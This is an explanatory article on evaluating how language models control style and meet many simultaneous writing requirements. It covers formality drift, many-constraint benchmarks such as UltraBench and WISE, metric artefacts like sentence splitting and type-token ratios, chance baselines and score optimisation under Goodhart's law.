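Models can change several attributes of a text even when the prompt names none, so a tester first needs to know what those changes are. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. When the prompt asked them to "improve" a story, contractions fell by 31% on average and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words got 8.5% longer. Vocabulary variety rose by 53%, on the same kind of measure that Chang and colleagues use. The changes were about as large when the prompt said only "Please rewrite the following story."

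So part of the rise in formality after "make this harder to read" may come from rewriting itself, whatever the instruction. But this drift probably doesn't explain why models do worse when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions. A drift towards formality would help with "harder and more formal" and hurt "easier and less formal", which are both in the group with the lower error. In the group with the higher error, it would help with "easier and more formal" and hurt "harder and less formal". If the test contains similar numbers of all four kinds of request, these effects should roughly cancel out within each group.

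A better test would give a model the same texts with three requests: rewrite this, make it harder to read, and make it easier to read. If formality rises by the same amount each time, the cause is drift that happens in any rewrite. If it rises most for the harder version and falls for the easier one, the model links formality with difficulty.

The tester could then compare this link with the same link in human writing. In a large collection of human texts, formality might rise by 2 points for each additional grade of difficulty. If the ratio is the same in the model's rewrites, the model may just be reproducing what it learned. If formality rises by 5 points per grade, the model has exaggerated the link. The collection would need texts of the same kind as the sources, because a mixture of novels and contracts could make the human link look stronger than it is within either genre.

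A tester can check whether two attributes changed together because both depend on a third, such as length, by holding the third constant. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain answers without lists. The trained model gave unprompted warnings about investments, such as that customers could lose their money, about 22 percentage points less often than the original. When Han assigned both models the same lengths, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points for answers of 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Most of the drop therefore came from shorter answers. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of answers in the warnings test.

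The same approach would work for difficulty and formality. A tester could hold the average sentence length constant and see whether asking for harder text still makes the text more formal. Or they could measure formality in a second way, such as counting contractions.

### Could a careful editor do better?

Human writers can revise a text without changing its style as much as models do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with comments from an expert. The students had revised their own essays, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

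Using fewer pronouns raises the formality score, so this is the same kind of shift that Chang and colleagues found. But the students weren't trying to make their essays harder or easier. Their edits may have had few side effects because they changed little.

Text simplification allows a fairer comparison between models and human editors, because both are trying to make a text easier. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) compares their edits and reports that models without special training rely too much on deletion when they simplify whole documents. Some of the apparent simplification is therefore lost content, and the text ends up shorter than an editor would have made it.

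An editor who knew the formulas could probably separate difficulty from formality better than the prompted models did, by using nouns instead of pronouns and keeping sentences short. It's less clear how well an editor would do with only the instruction "slightly harder, but no more formal", which is all the models had. To find out, a tester would have to give editors the same texts and prompts as the models and ask readers whether the results still sound natural.

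## What happens when dozens of requirements are made at once?

When a prompt contains dozens of requirements, models usually meet most of them but almost never all of them. *ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) found this with about 80 requirements per prompt, most of them about keywords, letter counts and layout. A model that had a one-in-five chance of missing each requirement, independently of the others, would also almost never meet all 80, so this result is weak evidence that models can't coordinate many requirements.

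### Building a prompt with 80 requirements

A list of 80 requirements can easily contain contradictions, and a model may not point them out. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o instructions with one or two contradictions, and it answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases.

Like Elgaar and Amiri, Yun and colleagues avoid impossible requests by starting from an existing text, here a web text of 256 to 2,048 tokens. A program records properties the text already has, such as its number of sentences. It then edits the text to support more requirements by highlighting phrases, dividing the text into sections, inserting given sentences, adding a postscript and replacing names with placeholders like "[location]". Each property becomes an instruction, such as to write at least 12 sentences. The example stays in the test only if the edited text passes every check.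 There are 27 types of checkable requirement, and a prompt can use one type many times with different words or letters. The 1,293 test prompts have an average of 74.7 requirements each.

GPT-4.1 then extracts up to five looser requirements from the text, about its theme, situation, writing style, tone and use of examples. Each prompt has an average of 4.8 of these requirements.

One prompt asks for a casual, lighthearted blog post about gluten-free travel in Italy. The post must include 18 keywords, among them "steward" and "flagged", and avoid 13 other words. It must use the letter g fewer than 34 times and the letter k at least six times, and mention a person, a place and a product. The edited web text shows that a post can meet all these requirements, but not that it can also be good.

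### What the models get right

Yun and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 or earlier. A program checked the 75 or so exact requirements, and GPT-4.1 judged the looser ones with a yes or no. These are the results when the prompt simply listed everything:

| Model | Checkable requirements met | Judged requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 95.0% |
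| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 93.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 67.6% |

No model met all the checkable requirements in any prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B is a far weaker model than GPT-4.1 but scores only 8 points lower on checkable requirements. One reason may be that some requirements are easy to meet by chance. A post about Italian food will avoid most of the 13 forbidden words even if the prompt doesn't forbid them. Yun and colleagues don't report how often requirements would be met by chance, so it's unclear how much of the 72% comes from following instructions.

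The 96% for GPT-4.1 may be too high, since the same model extracted the looser requirements, wrote the texts and judged them. Model judges can be too lenient even on requirements that a program can check. In *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged answers to prompts with ten such requirements. It judged that 65.7% of the answers met all ten, while a program found that only 21.3% did.

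The type of requirement matters more than the choice of model:

| Type | Example | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | no commas | 92% | 91% | 69% |
| Content | include a keyword | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| Format | valid JSON | 86% | 61% | 50% |
| Frequency | fewer than 34 letters g | 69% | 72% | 64% |
| Structure | number of paragraphs | 67% | 68% | 57% |

Yun and colleagues call format the hardest type, which is true of GPT-4o and Llama but not of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had more trouble with structure and frequency, which often require keeping count over the whole text, whereas a keyword only has to appear somewhere in it. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a similar difference in 15 newer models. With each requirement added to the prompt, the success rate for structural requirements fell by about twice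 as large a share of its initial value as the rate for requirements about words.

### Grouping, planning and splitting

Yun and colleagues also tried other ways of presenting the requirements. These are the shares of checkable requirements met:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 80.3% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| Similar requirements grouped together | 84.3% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
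| Plan first, then write | 78.8% | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| Split over two turns | 80.0% | 71.4% | 60.4% |
| Split over three turns | 79.7% | 70.7% | 53.0% |

Grouping helped all seven models. Most of GPT-4.1's gain came from frequency requirements, where its compliance rose from 69% to 82%, while its compliance with content requirements fell slightly.

Planning didn't help much, and Vasileva found no consistent benefit from it in GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro either. When the list is split, the model writes part of the text in each turn and receives new requirements each time, so a later part can break a limit that the earlier parts stayed within. Splitting hurt Tulu the most, and its success on judged requirements fell from 85% to 26% over three turns.

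Yun and colleagues then had a language model sort the errors. Most of GPT-4.1's errors were failed attempts, such as the wrong number of bullet points. Llama also left out many requirements, and in the split versions omissions became its most common error. Yun and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 tries to follow the requirements but lacks precision, while Llama often overlooks them. But the kind of error depends partly on the kind of requirement. A missing keyword counts as an omission, but a wrong length looks like a failed attempt even if the model ignored the requirement, because every text has some number of words.

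### Does the position in the prompt matter?

Yun and colleagues tested the effect of position by shuffling the requirements in 1,080 prompts for three small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The models followed later requirements more often, with success rates rising from about 69% at the start of the list to 73% at the end.

The same three researchers had reported the opposite a few months earlier. In *UltraGen* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B were less likely to meet a requirement the later it appeared in the prompt. Both tests included Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.

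The prompts and scores also differed. UltraGen used about 46 requirements per web text, with only eight checkable types, and gave each type equal weight in the score. Yun and colleagues describe shuffling the requirements only for UltraBench. If the UltraGen prompts listed the types in a fixed order, the later types may simply have been harder. This possibility makes the UltraBench result more credible, although the paper doesn't discuss the contradiction.

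Yun and colleagues support the UltraBench result by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. The last third of the prompt received the most attention. It is also the part closest to the text being written, so the measurements don't prove that attention caused the difference in success.

Other tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and the length of the list:

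- Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a study in which models had to include up to 20 given words. GPT-4 included the early words more often, and Llama 3-8B the late ones.
- With up to 12 requirements in random order, Vasileva found almost no link between position and success. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link with up to ten.
- In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), a test with up to 500 required keywords, models missed late keywords more often than early ones. Kutomanov notes that this difference peaked at 150 to 200 keywords and then shrank again.

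A user therefore can't count on a model to follow the last requirements more closely. Even in UltraBench, the difference of about 4 points is small compared with the 25-point gap between the types of requirement GPT-4.1 follows best and worst.

### Why no model meets everything

UltraBench's strictest score is all-or-nothing: a text with 74 of 75 requirements met counts the same as a text with none. If a model meets each of $n$ requirements with probability $p$, and success on one has no bearing on the others, its chance of meeting all of them is

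$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n$$

For 75 requirements, this gives:

| Success rate on each requirement | Chance of meeting all 75 | Expected successes in 1,293 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 in 100 million | 0.00007 |
| 90% | 0.04% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 2% | 28 |
| 99% | 47% | 608 |

GPT-4.1 is in the first row, so it would almost certainly have scored zero even if the requirements had not interfered with each other. In a test of this size, a model would need to meet each requirement about 91% of the time before it would be likely to produce even one response that met them all.

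Real failures are not fully independent. Suppose a model meets every requirement in 80% of its texts and none in the rest. Its average and its all-or-nothing score are then both 80%. A milder case appears in UltraBench. A version of Llama-3.2-3B that Yun and colleagues trained on their own examples met 75.9% of the checkable requirements, and met all of them in 0.78% of prompts, or about ten texts. If failures were independent, it would have met all of them in about one text in a billion. Perhaps the prompts where it succeeded had unusually few or unusually easy requirements.

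### What would show a failure to coordinate?

A tester can check whether requirements interfere with each other by comparing how often a model meets a requirement given alone with how often it meets the same requirement given alongside others. Harada and colleagues made this comparison with 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten compatible requirements.

GPT-4o met 94% of requirements when it was given one at a time and 85% when it was given ten at once. It met all ten in 21% of its texts. Multiplying ten rates of 85% gives a prediction of 20%, while multiplying ten rates of 94% gives 54%. Across six models, predictions for ten requirements were off by 2 percentage points when based on rates for requirements given together, and by 34 points when based on rates for requirements given one at a time.

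So multiplication explains much of the drop, but each requirement also becomes harder to meet when there are others. The task itself could still be the cause of this added difficulty. Kutomanov points out that requirements on the same text limit each other even when they are compatible. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines below a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the others asked for a licence notice, and the long sentences in that notice may have broken the limit.

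Kutomanov avoids this problem by having a model replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. Each rule applies to different words, so following one never makes another harder. GPT-4o mini still made more errors as the list grew, and its accuracy fell to 95% at about 37 rules. This is good evidence of a limit in the model itself, but it comes from one small model and a task very different from following style instructions.

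Vasileva found that failures of different requirements were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. The strongest correlations were between requirements that depend on the same quantity. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on that number. UltraBench probably has many such correlations, because a longer text tends to contain more of every letter.

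Yun and colleagues did not measure how often models meet each requirement alone, so their zeros could come from either poor coordination or ordinary errors that add up.

### Newer models

Models got much better at including required keywords between 2025 and 2026. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test and found that newer models included all 500. When 5,000 words were required, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of them. That report would still fail under all-or-nothing scoring because about 50 words were missing.

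Lists of mixed requirements remain harder. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked for a short essay with a set range of words, a set number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. All further rules required or banned particular words. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule:

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
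|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a list of 40 as in a list of ten, multiplying those rates would have given 77% instead of 24%. The rules therefore became harder to follow together, even though most of the added ones were simple. The length limit is a likely reason, since Eliav's essay can't grow to fit more keywords as a business report can.

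Even a few requirements can be difficult if they are unusual. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three checkable requirements over a conversation and scored the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every requirement in 48.4% of tasks. The tasks were possible, since a strong model had solved each one at least once in up to eight attempts.

Multiplying the success rates for single requirements would have underestimated how often models met three at once. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three requirements as with one, even when their rate with one was only 16%. A rate of 16% would therefore fall to about 5%, whereas multiplication predicts 0.4%. The selection of tasks may explain this, because sets of three hard requirements were less likely to be solved and therefore less likely to be included in the test.

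### How much of this is style?

A typical UltraBench prompt has roughly 80 requirements, but only two are directly about style, one for the writing style and one for the tone. Both are coarse. Many of the checkable requirements only set limits, so a text of 50 sentences satisfies "at least 12". UltraBench therefore tests whether models can follow many requirements at once, but mostly not whether they can produce precise amounts. Elgaar and Amiri's test with 40 numerical targets comes closer to measuring that.

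The all-or-nothing score of zero comes from the checkable requirements alone. If GPT-4.1 met each judged requirement independently 96.2% of the time, it would meet all of them in about 83% of prompts. Doing well on one kind of requirement also doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. In ComplexIF, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on checkable requirements, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on judged ones such as tone and audience.

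Meeting the checkable requirements can even make the style worse. In the post about Italy, the model introduces a cook as "(PERSON: Chef Marco)" and describes a bakery with "a special flagged tray". The label and the odd adjective help satisfy the requirements, but a travel writer wouldn't use them.

Training on such examples involved a similar trade-off. When Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the edited UltraBench texts, the share of checkable requirements it met rose from 70.8% to 75.9%, but the share of judged ones fell from 83.0% to 58.5%. In UltraGen, they had trained the same model to reconstruct web texts from their requirements and found the opposite. Its score on judged requirements rose from 67 to 81, while its score on checkable ones fell from 34 to 31. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the training texts may explain why they moved in opposite directions.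 The UltraBench texts contained inserted sentences and placeholders, so the model may have learned to produce text that reads as if a program had altered it.

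## When does a score mislead about the style of the text?

A *metric artefact* is a difference in scores caused by the measurement method rather than the style of the texts. For example, replacing a semicolon with a full stop can change a text's reading grade by several points, and rewording a request can change which model ranks first. Many artefacts take little work to detect, because the check only requires scoring existing texts.

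### Full stops and word lists

Suppose every sentence in a text has 24 words, and an editor cuts each one in two by changing only the punctuation. The number of syllables per word stays the same, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade changes by

$$0.39 \cdot 12 - 0.39 \cdot 24 = -4.68$$

Shortening the sentences without changing any words makes the text score 4.7 grades easier. That is almost half of the scale Chang and colleagues use for reading difficulty, which spans about ten grades. Shorter sentences help some readers, but probably not by almost five school years. In the museum passage, replacing the first full stop with a semicolon raises the grade from 6.0 to 9.9.

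A simple remedy is to report sentence length and word length alongside the readability grade. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the papers' reading-ease score fell from 29.4 to 22.3, which means the text became harder to read. The average sentence also got shorter, from 22.9 to 21.9 words, which on its own would have raised the score, so longer words must account for the whole decline.

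A text's average word length can rise even if the writer doesn't choose longer words. Kosch and colleagues think that authors increasingly write "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". The shorter phrase contains no new word, but dropping "of" and "the" raises the average from 2.2 to 3 syllables per word.

Measured sentence length also depends on the program that splits the text into sentences. If it treats the full stop in "e.g." as the end of a sentence, it cuts one sentence into two. Lists can cause the opposite error. If a model writes eight bullet points of six words each, without full stops, a program that looks only for end punctuation counts one sentence of 48 words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is then 16.4 higher than it would be for eight separate sentences. This error alone could decide a comparison between a model that often writes lists and one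 that writes paragraphs.

Kosch and colleagues published all their rules for splitting text into sentences, including 32 abbreviations and initials that don't end a sentence. They also calculated two readability formulas that count letters instead of syllables, which rules out a faulty syllable counter as the cause of the decline. Both formulas still need a sentence count, so a tester can check the splitting by running a second splitter on the same texts and reading the ones whose grade changes most.

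Measures based on word lists have a similar weakness. Kosch and colleagues count hedges, such as "perhaps", and boosters, such as "clearly", by looking up each word in a list. The program first converts the text to lower case, and its lists include "may" as a hedge and "key" as a booster, so it counts one of each in "Press the left key in May". These errors matter little if such words are equally common in all the texts, but they would distort a comparison between a keyboard manual and a novel.

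### When length changes everything else

The median length of the papers in this collection grew from 2,704 words in 1982 to 10,973 in 2026. The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, so a drop in the ratio over these years could look like a shrinking vocabulary even if authors chose their words exactly as before.

The *moving-average type-token ratio* avoids this by averaging ratios from stretches of the same length. A program calculates the ratio for words 1 to 500, then for words 2 to 501, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results. If a text of 500 words, 250 of them different, is repeated once, the ordinary ratio drops from 0.50 to 0.25. The moving average stays at 0.50 because every 500-word window contains the same words in a rotated order. This is also a weakness, because the moving average misses any repetition at least a window's length apart.

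Another remedy is to compare only the opening of each text. Kosch and colleagues also calculated their measures on the first 1,500 words, but this covers 41% of a typical early paper and only 15.5% of a typical recent one, so for recent papers the measures mainly reflect the introductions. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the comparison of 2021–2023 with 2024–2026 on the full texts. The moving average rose by 6.1% on the full texts and by 5.3% on the openings, so the result does not depend on which of the two is used.

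A 500-word window is too long for a 200-word chat reply. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared passages of 150 to 250 words built from the same utterances, rewritten in simpler or richer English. The simpler version's moving-average ratio was 0.015 below that of a neutral paraphrase, and the richer version's was 0.019 above it. A modest difference in length could easily change the ordinary ratio by more than that.

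Counts depend on length even more directly. Of the 36 attributes that Elgaar and Amiri list for their test, 25 are totals that tend to grow with the text, such as the numbers of nouns, clauses and characters. PPLM, one of the methods they compared, missed the target number of words by 51 on average and also had the largest errors on content words and sophisticated words.

If a text were two standard deviations too high on all 25 totals and perfect on the other 11 attributes, its mean squared error would be 4 × 25/36 = 2.8. A model that gets no targets scores better, at 2.0, though the text's only fault may be that it is too long. In practice the penalty would be smaller, because rare features such as mentions of laws don't increase in proportion to length. A tester can divide the totals by the number of words and score length only once, as a separate attribute.

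### What counts as part of the text

The first page of each conference paper carries a copyright notice, and the program that extracted the text often mixed this notice into the introduction. When Kosch and colleagues measured how many phrases different papers share, 20 of the 25 papers they sampled from 2020 contained phrases from the notice. In 2019, only 6% of papers carried it. Shared phrasing appeared to decline in recent years, but after they removed the notices, the data showed a modest rise instead.

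A score can mislead when a chat model introduces its rewrite with a line such as "Here is a more formal version", because the score may include that line. A tester has to decide whether to count such lines as part of the text, and apply the same rule to every model.

Programs also count words by different rules. "Rates fell by 12 in 2019" has six words if a program splits at spaces, but four by the rules of Kosch and colleagues, which ignore numerals. A model that counts correctly by one rule can fail a test that uses the other.

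### What would a text score if it ignored the request?

An error of 1.08 or a success rate of 22% means little without a *chance level*, the score a model would get if its output were unrelated to the target values.

For a mean squared error in standard deviations, the chance level follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the target values of an attribute have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the model's texts have an average of $b$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between targets and texts. Then the expected error is

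$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s^2 + 1 - 2rs$$

If a model ignores the targets but its texts match their average and spread ($b = 0$, $s = 1$, $r = 0$), the error is 2. If the model always produces the average amount ($b = 0$, $s = 0$), the error is 1. A model that ignores the targets can therefore halve its error by making its texts more monotonous.

In the comparison by Elgaar and Amiri, the model without targets had an average error of 2.00, which matches the calculation. LingGen, their trained model, had an error of 1.08, slightly worse than if its texts were always average. But the formula also gives 1.08 for texts that vary as much as the targets and correlate with them at 0.46, so the score alone isn't enough to tell some control from none.

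The errors on individual attributes help. If an attribute has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an output fixed at the average misses by about 71% as much as an unrelated text does. Applying this to the average absolute errors of the model without targets gives an estimate to compare the others with:

| Attribute | Always average (estimate) | Llama 3.1-70B, prompted | LingGen |
|---|---|---|---|
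| Words | 10.0 | 10.43 | 1.76 |
| Content words | 4.9 | 6.04 | 1.50 |
| Sophisticated words | 2.5 | 4.30 | 1.28 |
| Share of words that are different | 8 points | 8 points | 6 points |

LingGen clearly controls the three counts, but its advantage on the share of different words is small. Llama does no better than the estimate on any of the four measures. It came closer to the targets than the model without targets on three of them, but this is only weak evidence that Llama used the numbers in its prompt, because texts of constant, average length would also have come closer.

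If LingGen is so accurate on these counts, its average of 1.08 must come from large errors elsewhere, possibly on rare attributes. Suppose 2% of texts mention a law, always once. The standard deviation is then 0.14, so a single unrequested mention is an error of about 7 standard deviations and adds 51 to the sum of squares. Reporting the median across attributes, or the error on each one, would keep a few such attributes from dominating the result.

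Llama's average error of 3.11 doesn't prove that it ignored its targets either. Texts that correlate with the targets at 0.5 and vary as much as the targets would get the same score if their mean were 1.45 standard deviations too high or too low. Reporting $b$, $s$ and $r$ separately would show whether Llama ignored its targets.

Elgaar and Amiri write that they used standardised values as targets, but they don't state whether they converted these back to ordinary numbers for Llama's prompt. If they didn't, that could also explain Llama's result, because a model that doesn't know the average couldn't interpret a request for "−0.4 sentences". Their printed examples suggest that Llama did get ordinary numbers. The targets there include 4 sentences and 11 sophisticated words, and Llama wrote the right number of sentences each time, which it could hardly have done from standardised values. The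 paper should still state which values Llama received, because the whole comparison depends on it.

A score can also improve without becoming better than chance. Elgaar and Amiri rebuilt LingGen on two other small models to test their training method, which hides some of the targets. The method lowered the error from 2.58 to 2.04 on Pythia-410M and from 2.69 to 2.47 on GPT-2, but neither result is below the 2.0 expected from unrelated texts.

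### Chance when the scale has bands

GPT-3.5 succeeded 22% of the time on the test by Alhafni and colleagues, which divides each of 52 attributes into 3 to 10 bands. Picking a band at random would succeed 16% of the time, averaged over all the attributes.

The researchers' figures for improvement over chance imply an even higher chance level. For the number of sentences, which has ten bands, they report a success rate of 23.0% and an improvement of 106.6% for a model trained without profiles. These figures fit only if random picks succeed 11.1% of the time, as they would with nine bands. The other attributes show the same pattern, so either each attribute's list has one band too many or the chance calculation is off by one. With one band fewer per attribute, the average chance level is 20%, and GPT-3.5 scores barely above it.

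Picking a band at random is also too weak a baseline when most texts fall in the same band. For one rare grammatical relation with three bands, a model that wasn't given the target profile landed in the right band 83.0% of the time, which is a 66% improvement over chance by the formula. With the profile, the rate was 82.2%. The same model without the profile is therefore a better baseline than a random pick, at least for rare features.

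Some of the results look like a programming error. Auxiliary verbs appear twice among the attributes, as a part of speech with an average of 13.8 per text and as a grammatical relation with an average of 8.9. Yet both have the same success rates, 23.4% without profiles and 43.1% with them. Three other pairs of attributes also have identical success rates, and in each pair the two names differ only in capitalization ("DET" and "det"). The scoring program probably ignored capitalization and overwrote one result with the other. A few wrong results hardly change an average over 52 attributes, but testing the program on a text with known counts would have caught the error.

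### Targets that do not suit a single text

Alhafni and colleagues' profiles are averages, which an author's own texts will often miss. Suppose the lengths of an author's posts are normally distributed with a mean of 240 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the requested band is 220 to 260 words. Only 16% of the author's own posts would fall in that band. A model that always wrote 240 words would score 100%, but it would resemble the author less than a model that scored 16% because its lengths varied as the author's do.

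The missing comparison, how often authors match their own profiles, would require no new text. The researchers set aside 10,818 texts by the same authors for testing, and the program that scores the models could score these too. For example, if authors matched on length 35% of the time, the best model's 33% would be close to the most that imitation can achieve. A tester who wants imitation could also compare the whole spread of an author's texts with the spread of the model's.

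Changing one target in a profile while keeping the others can make the profile impossible to match. Alhafni and colleagues tested their model's sensitivity this way, moving one attribute at a time to another band. Their attributes include the number of sentences and the number of grammatical roots. The parser gives each sentence exactly one root, so the two numbers are always equal, and no text can match a profile that changes only one of them. This contradiction may have done little harm, because they only checked whether the attribute moved in the right direction. A test that measured distance from the target would have lowered the model's score.

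### One requirement, many wordings

Most tests express each requirement in a single fixed way. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, showed how much the result can depend on that choice. Their test, WISE, asks for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words on 100 simple topics, and states the same requirement in several ways. Thirteen models answered each version three times. These are the average results for 11 of them, leaving out two Gemini models that almost always failed:

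| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

In a second round, "Use no word count except N" brought the rate down to 18.7%. The plain wording scored 49.2%, almost the same as before, so the differences are not just random variation between runs.

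Few users would write the strangest of these sentences, but scores can also fall with wording that is neither strange nor negative. Nine models scored 54.9% with the plain instruction and 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which a user might well write. Zhan and colleagues chose this version because the number comes at the end, but it also differs from the plain instruction in length and grammar.

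Ambiguous wording doesn't explain the drop either. Five people judged what the instructions meant, and for every wording, at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, yet models met it 12 points less often than the plain version.

The effect varies with the requirement. When the task was to use a keyword exactly once, six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a plain instruction and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. Most of the additional failures were answers without the keyword, so perhaps the models took "avoid" to apply to the word itself. For a required length of 8 to 12 words, success fell less, from 89.4% to 80.6%. When the models had to produce data in a strict format, they succeeded more often with the "avoid" version (20.6%) than with the plain one (13.1%).

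The wording of the instruction also changed the models' rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places.

Some of these swaps are probably due to chance. Each model gave 300 answers per wording, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and two models with similar rates can easily swap ranks. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice, so the number of swaps between those two runs would be a natural baseline for chance.

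They recommend reporting the average over several wordings (42.5% for the six in the table), the worst result (28.9%), and the gap between best and worst (21.2 points). The worst result depends on how odd the tester's wordings are, so it can only be interpreted alongside the list of wordings. The absolute rates may also underestimate some models, since GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off and could not count before answering.

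WISE covers word counts, keywords and format, but not degrees of humour or formality. Wording is likely to matter at least as much for these, because "somewhat formal" has no exact meaning. Zhou and colleagues found large errors with standard phrases, which also suggests this.

### Comparing systems under unequal conditions

Comparing scores can mislead when methods were tested with different numbers of targets. With 40 targets, the method of Alhafni and colleagues has an error of 0.60, far lower than the 1.58 of a method called Mix&Match. But the main table of Elgaar and Amiri makes Mix&Match look better, because it gives the error of the Alhafni method as 1.71, an average over tests with 1 to 40 targets. Mix&Match is so slow that it ran only with 40.

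Differences between papers can be larger still, because each paper may use its own prompts, texts and measures. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. They gave every method the same starting texts, and cleaned and scored all the output in the same way. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the scores from three classifiers so that no single classifier could decide the result.

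They could compare eight of the new scores with the original papers. Five were lower and three were higher:

| Method and attribute | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
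| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The old and new scores correlated at only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with eight pairs. A method's published score was therefore a poor guide to how it would do here.

But the new scores may be wrong. With two possible sentiments, a method that ignores the request gets 50%, and DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% with all three classifiers. Another method, Multi CTG, got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9%, and both 12.5%, while chance would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Results this close to chance suggest that the requested sentiment or topic never reached the model in the rerun. Lorandi and Belz ran each method's published code as a black box, so such a fault would be easy to miss. Reproducing a method's original result before changing the conditions would reveal it.

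The choice of classifier can change which system scores higher, even when the texts are identical. GeDi matched the requested sentiment in 97.6% of cases according to one classifier and 81.0% according to another, while Prior CTG stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three classifiers.

A score averaged over two attributes can look good even if many texts get only one of them right. When a request set both sentiment and topic, Prior CTG averaged 75.2% over the two attributes but got both right in only 53.9% of its texts. Earlier papers typically reported the average.

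## Does training or searching against a measure give real control?

Replacing a full stop with a semicolon can raise a text's reading grade by several points. Prompting alone doesn't favor such a change, but a program that keeps the best-scoring text favors anything that improves the score, and so does training a model to score better. Superficial changes like this may improve the score more than good writing does. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, researchers who trained models to produce text that shared more words with a reference got high-scoring output that wasn't fluent.

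A simple model shows how much of a gain is real. Suppose a measured value $m$ is the sum of the true amount of an attribute, $t$, and an error $e$, such as a judge's liking for exclamation marks. If both follow independent bell curves around 0, a text with the measured value $m$ has an expected true amount of

$$E[t \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m$$

where $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations. If these are equal, only half of the apparent gain from picking the best-scoring text is real. Training can do worse than this, because it changes which texts the model writes. If exclamation marks raise the score more easily than humour does, the model may learn to write exclamation marks.

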